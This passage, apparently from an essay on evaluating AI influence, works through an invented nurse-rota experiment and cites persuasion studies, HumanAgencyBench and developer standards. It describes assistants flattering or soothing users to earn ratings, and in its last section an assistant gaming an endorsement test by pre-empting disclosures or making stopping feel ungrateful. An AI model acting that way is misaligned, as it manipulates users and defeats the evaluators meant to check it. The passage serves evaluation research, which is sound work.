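| Capability conditions | Stating the other side | Whether people understand what they turned down | Someone has to grade the answers | It favours articulate people |
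| Capability conditions | Actual use of the exit | Whether people can refuse in practice | A working alternative has to exist | People may stay because they are happy or because leaving is costly |

### Measuring the influence

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used a coin flip to decide which option each analyst's agent would favour. Choosing the assistant's lean at random works the same way. Without random assignment, the comparison could mislead, because an assistant may encourage the nurses who already want to stay. Their choices would then match its lean even if it had no effect on them.

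A coin flip should not decide whether someone leaves a job, so the evaluator should use choices that have two defensible answers and are easy to reverse. This excludes many of the decisions where influence matters most. For those, the evaluator has to use hypothetical cases or observe real ones without interfering.

A large lean effect shows that the AI influenced people, but not that it subverted their reflection. The evaluator can learn more about how the AI influenced them by running the same lean with different restrictions on the AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models that argued for the theories substantially increased belief in them. When the researchers told a model to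 give only accurate information, it increased belief far less, so much of its influence had probably depended on inaccurate claims.

Other restrictions could test for other methods. If an assistant that leans towards staying loses most of its effect once it has to mention the clinic, then it was keeping nurses on the ward mainly by leaving the clinic out. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the adviser that used psychological tactics rarely invented facts, so banning false claims alone would probably have made little difference to it.

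An evaluation is more informative if it records what people do as well as what they say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A donation costs money, so it is better evidence than stated agreement that an AI adviser changed what someone wanted to do. It still doesn't prove endorsement, because people can regret a donation.

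### Short conversations and long use

How much influence an evaluation finds depends on how people encounter the AI. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

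Kalla concludes that experiments in which people have to discuss a topic probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into such conversations. But the nurse in version B raised the subject herself after every bad shift, and the assistant was encouraging a wish she may already have had. An evaluation should therefore let people bring up topics as they normally would, and report how often the topic came up alongside the size of the effect. Kalla's comparison group also used a chatbot, so the experiment could not detect effects that ordinary chatbots have on all their users.

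The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. Many of its findings come from short text conversations, including the finding that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views. In three experiments, the Institute tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, so the results are unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of one topic.

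To measure lasting effects, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly over time. Gausen reports that in studies of this kind, people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Someone who only counted visits would have concluded that people approved more and more. An evaluator should therefore measure both use and enjoyment, and do so more than once.

### Disclosing the influence and asking again

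Costello and colleagues came close to testing whether a belief survives reflection. After an AI had talked people into a conspiracy theory, later corrections reversed the effect. Yet people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and they reported greater trust in AI.

A correction tells people what was false, while a disclosure tells them how the AI influenced them. Someone might drop a belief after one but not the other. With enough participants, it is best to give some people only the disclosure, some only the opposing case, and some both.

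The disclosure also has to match what happens outside the experiment. In a trial that randomly assigns which position the AI argues for, the true explanation is that the position was chosen at random. Nurses will probably mind that less than they would mind learning that soothing them was good for business. A developer who wants to know whether users accept an assistant trained on their ratings therefore has to run the trial with that assistant and tell participants about the ratings.

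### An invented example

Suppose 600 nurses have to choose between a fixed rota (A) and a flexible one (B), both reasonable. The evaluator randomly assigns 200 of them to an assistant that leans towards A, 200 to an assistant that leans towards B, and 200 to no AI. Everyone can change rota later. After the nurses have chosen, the evaluator tells those with an assistant that its lean was chosen at random, gives them the best case for the other rota, and asks them to choose again two weeks later.

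| | AI leans to A | AI leans to B | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Chose A at first | 160 (80%) | 60 (30%) | 110 (55%) |
| Satisfied with the assistant | 90% | 90% | – |
| Chose A two weeks after disclosure and an opposing case | 130 (65%) | 90 (45%) | – |

The lean effect is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The two leans were equally powerful, since each moved the share choosing A by 25 points from the no-AI group's 55%.

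If no nurse reacts against the assistant by choosing the opposite of what it favours, then 30% would choose A and 20% would choose B whichever way it leaned, and the remaining half, 100 nurses in each group, would choose whatever it favoured. Only 20 nurses in each group were dissatisfied, so at least 80 of those 100 were satisfied with an assistant that would have led them to the other rota if the coin had landed differently. Satisfaction was 90% in both groups, so the developer could have reported the same figure with either lean.

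Two weeks later, the lean effect is 65 − 45 = 20 points, give or take about 10. This does not yet show that 20 points of the influence passed the test of reflection or that the other 30 failed it.

The opposing case is also an influence, because it pushes the group that first heard the case for A towards B, and the other group towards A. If some nurses follow whoever spoke last, the lean effect will shrink without any reflection. To check this, the evaluator could split the no-AI group and give one half the written case for A and the other half the written case for B. If a written case moves their choices as much as the assistant did, nurses are easily swayed on this question, and the drop from 50 to 20 is little evidence about the assistant in particular.

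The evaluator should also ask about satisfaction again, separately from the choice of rota.

### Ordinary drift

People's answers can also change when nobody tries to change them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one taken from a published paper. Typically about three weeks later, the same researchers rated another selection of AI ideas and, without being warned, the same published idea again. In the original version of the study, with 57 researchers, ratings of the unchanged idea rose by 0.61 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

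The revised version includes 63 researchers and keeps all the outliers. The rise is now 0.44 points, and its statistical significance depends on how one treats the outliers. The study is therefore weaker evidence of a general upward drift than its title suggests, but it still illustrates well why a control is necessary.

Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune their system to pick better ideas. The second selection of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the unchanged idea's rating rose even more. Subtracting each person's change on that idea turned the gain of 0.29 into a loss of 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Without the unchanged idea, the team might well have reported that the tuning worked.

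The study also gives reason for caution in interpreting individual ratings. In the original version, one person's rating had to move by about 3.1 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than noise. If a nurse's rating of her assistant falls from nine to seven after a disclosure, she may simply have been in a worse mood. The average rating from 200 nurses is far more reliable.

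In the rota example, drift that affects everyone equally cancels out of the lean effect. If nurses in general came to like fixed rotas more over the two weeks, the share choosing A would rise in both AI groups, and the difference between them would stay about the same. The no-AI group still needs a second measurement. If its share choosing A rose from 55% to 60%, the surviving influence would be 5 points among nurses who heard the assistant argue for A and 15 points among those who heard it argue for B, rather than 10 points in each group.

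Fading doesn't cancel out, because people may forget an argument whether or not anyone tells them about the coin. Suppose two more groups hear the same leans and then simply wait, and their lean effect falls from 50 points to 35. Then 15 of the 30 lost points would have faded anyway, and the disclosure and the opposing case would account for only the other 15.

### Persuaded or settled in

By the same reasoning, a lean effect of 20 points means that about 40 nurses in each group still prefer a rota because the assistant favoured it. Some may have been persuaded by reasons. For example, the assistant might have told them that the nursery charges less for fixed days, and they might have rung the nursery and confirmed it.

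Others may have settled in by arranging childcare, telling their families and getting used to having Thursdays off. These are good reasons not to change rota now, but nurses who had started on the other rota would have similar reasons for keeping that one. Settling in could therefore produce a lasting lean effect even if the assistant's arguments had been worthless.

The capability measures help to tell these explanations apart. In the group whose assistant leaned towards A, 130 nurses chose A after two weeks, and about 90 of them would have done so under either lean. The evaluator can't identify the other 40, but can estimate by subtraction how they scored as a group on these measures.

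Suppose each nurse has to find the unsafe run of shifts in a sample rota without help. In the group whose assistant leaned towards B, 72 of the 90 nurses who chose A succeed. In the group whose assistant leaned towards A, 84 of the 130 who chose A succeed. If the 90 who would have chosen A anyway do equally well in both groups, then

84 − 72 = 12

of the remaining 40 succeed. That is 30%, compared with 80% of the nurses who would have chosen A anyway. Most of the 40 could not have judged the assistant's advice about safe rotas very well, so it is more likely that they settled in or took its word for it. If 104 of the 130 had succeeded, the same subtraction would give 32 of the 40, or 80%, and persuasion by reasons would be more plausible.

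With groups this small, the margin of error on the 30% is nearly 40 points either way, and reducing it to about 12 would take 2,000 nurses in each group. The subtraction also assumes that the assistant's lean doesn't affect how well people do the task. That seems reasonable for spotting unsafe shifts, but less so for stating the other side, because an assistant that argues for B teaches people the case for B.

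Asking someone to state the other side is more useful for finding out what their preference depends on. A nurse who chose the fixed rota for good reasons should be able to say what she gave up and what would change her mind. If she mentions the nursery, the evaluator can ask what she would do if its discount ended. A nurse who was persuaded by the discount should at least hesitate, while one who has got used to the rota will probably find another reason to keep it.

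Offering an exit then shows what people do when changing is easy. The hospital could offer a month on the other rota, pay for any childcare changes and guarantee each nurse her old rota back. If the lean effect disappears when switching is easy, the difficulty of switching was probably sustaining it. Nurses who try the other rota and come back have a preference based on experience of both. If hardly anyone takes up the offer, the evaluator learns much less, because the nurses may be content or just not curious.

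### What developers' standards and benchmarks cover

Developers have published standards that overlap with the three tests. Anthropic's constitution holds that people should, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude, which is a version of counterfactual reflection. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which bears on procedural independence. But a model that soothes people may be comfortable disclosing that it was trying to cheer them up. Both standards rely on the model's own assessment, and neither requires asking the user. The constitution generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and acknowledges that this makes a model's behaviour harder to evaluate.

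OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, said in its 2025 text that a model should not flatter users or steer them in pursuit of its own agenda. It counted concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. These rules concern how a model influences people, so they mainly cover procedural independence. The rule against flattery applies more clearly to version B than the rule about agendas does, since the assistant had only learned which replies earned high ratings.

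*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) turned similar ideas into an automated test of 25 models. It covers six behaviours, with 500 simulated user messages for each. Another model scores every reply, starting from ten and deducting points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that is missing | 24.2% | None directly |
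| Avoid value manipulation | Follows an unusual value the user has stated | 42.1% | Procedural independence |
| Correct misinformation | Corrects a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% | Capability: understanding |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major decision to the user | 39.2% | Capability: skill |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% | Capability: skill |
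| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% | Capability: alternatives |

None of these behaviours covers counterfactual reflection, because a simulated user who sends one message has no history of influence to reflect on. They also match the other tests only loosely. In the test of value manipulation, the simulated user might care enormously about palindromes and face a choice in which following that value costs money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the money. It could score full marks and still soothe a nurse for a year, since soothing her doesn't require opposing her stated values. A model might also lose points for asking probing questions about the palindromes, as a good philosophy tutor would.

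Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but had the worst score of any developer's models on value manipulation, at 25.1%. You can't tell from the score alone whether the models imposed conventional values or asked reasonable questions.

The test about important decisions is closer to the nurse's case. A simulated user asks the model to make a decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Models typically expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation. Average scores by developer ranged from 17.8% for xAI to 59.5% for Anthropic. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, though not necessarily better. On social boundaries, for example, the best Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

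### When AI has already influenced everyone

A no-AI group is a good baseline only if AI has not already shaped what its members want. Suppose 35% of nurses preferred fixed rotas before AI assistants existed, and ten years of using assistants raised this to 55%. An evaluator who then takes the assistants away from 200 nurses for an afternoon will find that about 55% choose fixed rotas, and may conclude that this is what nurses want without AI influence. Randomly assigning which option the assistant favours still works, but it measures only the effect of one more conversation.

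Short trials can't rule out large changes that build up slowly. If the shift that Kalla found over eight weeks kept accumulating at the same rate, it would exceed two standard deviations in ten years. There is no particular reason to expect that, since the effect might level off or fade, but a longer trial would be needed to find out. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a project that aims to follow users for several months, which is still short compared with how long people will use these systems. Its researchers suspect that some people may come to prefer the pleasing manner of language models and to value other people less by comparison.

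Evaluators have some substitutes for a group untouched by AI. They could randomly assign people to different assistants for years, but this would show only how the assistants' effects differ, not which effects they share. They could also compare hospitals that adopted AI early with hospitals that adopted it late, though those hospitals probably differ in other ways. Surveys from before AI assistants existed can show that opinion has changed, but not why.

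Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, fears that AI could entrench preferences that a better process of reflection would not have produced. If that happened to a whole population, presenting an opposing case might not reveal it, because the evaluators would share those preferences and might not think of the best arguments against them.

### Simulating the user's reflection

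Disclosing the influence, waiting and asking again is slow, so a developer might prefer to have an AI predict what each user would say. But a model that has learned to soothe people because they like being soothed may also predict that they would approve of it.

Using another company's model as the judge only partly solves the problem. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compares two ways of having a language model analyse documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. Judges based on models from three developers all preferred the more structured method. Four human experts, who didn't know which method had produced each analysis, were split. Four experts are too few to establish much, and they were not judging endorsement. Still, the result suggests that models from separate companies can share a preference that many people don't have.

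The AI judges in HumanAgencyBench also agreed with each other more than with people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, pairs of AI judges scored between 0.72 and 0.80, while the main judge scored 0.58 against the average human rating. Individual people scored even lower against the average of the other raters, at 0.32, so Sturgeon and colleagues reasonably take the comparison to support the AI judge.

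Agreement with the average person is less helpful for testing endorsement, because the question is whether this particular nurse would stand by her approval. An evaluator can check a simulation by having it predict the answers of 100 nurses, then telling the nurses what happened and asking whether they still approve. Suppose 60 nurses do, and the simulation correctly identifies all of them but wrongly adds ten others. It is right about 90% of the nurses, but every mistake favours the developer. An evaluator should therefore report the direction of the errors as well as their number.

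### When the test becomes a training target

In the 1990s, as Zhang and colleagues recount, American health systems adopted patients' reports of pain as a core measure of quality. Opioid prescriptions escalated and caused widespread harm. A measure of endorsement could also go badly wrong if developers trained AI systems to score well on it.

Suppose a developer rewards the assistant whenever a nurse still approves of it after the disclosure and the opposing case. The assistant could earn this reward by giving advice that stands up to scrutiny, but also by preparing her for the test. It might mention early on that some people distrust anything an AI recommends, so that she later dismisses the disclosure. It might teach her a weak case for leaving, which she can recite when someone asks her for the other side. It might remind her that she is free to stop at any time, but in a way that makes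 stopping feel ungrateful.

This could happen without anyone planning it, like the soothing in version B. It would make the nurse harder to help, because an evaluator who told her about the influence and heard her defend it would probably conclude that she endorsed it.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use their benchmark's scores as optimisation targets. A developer who keeps the scores out of the training data can still go against this advice by repeatedly revising a model until it passes the test, because this also optimises for the test, though more slowly than training on the scores would.

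It would help if the developer used some measurements during development and left others to an outside evaluator. For example, the developer might use disclosure and opposing cases, while the evaluator sets new unaided tasks and lets nurses switch rotas freely. Suppose the lean effect that remains after disclosure rises from 20 points to 40 with a new version of the assistant. If nurses do no better on the unaided tasks and the effect disappears when they can switch freely, the assistant has probably learned to pass the disclosure test. Once the developer revises the assistant in response to the evaluator's results, the evaluator will need new measurements.
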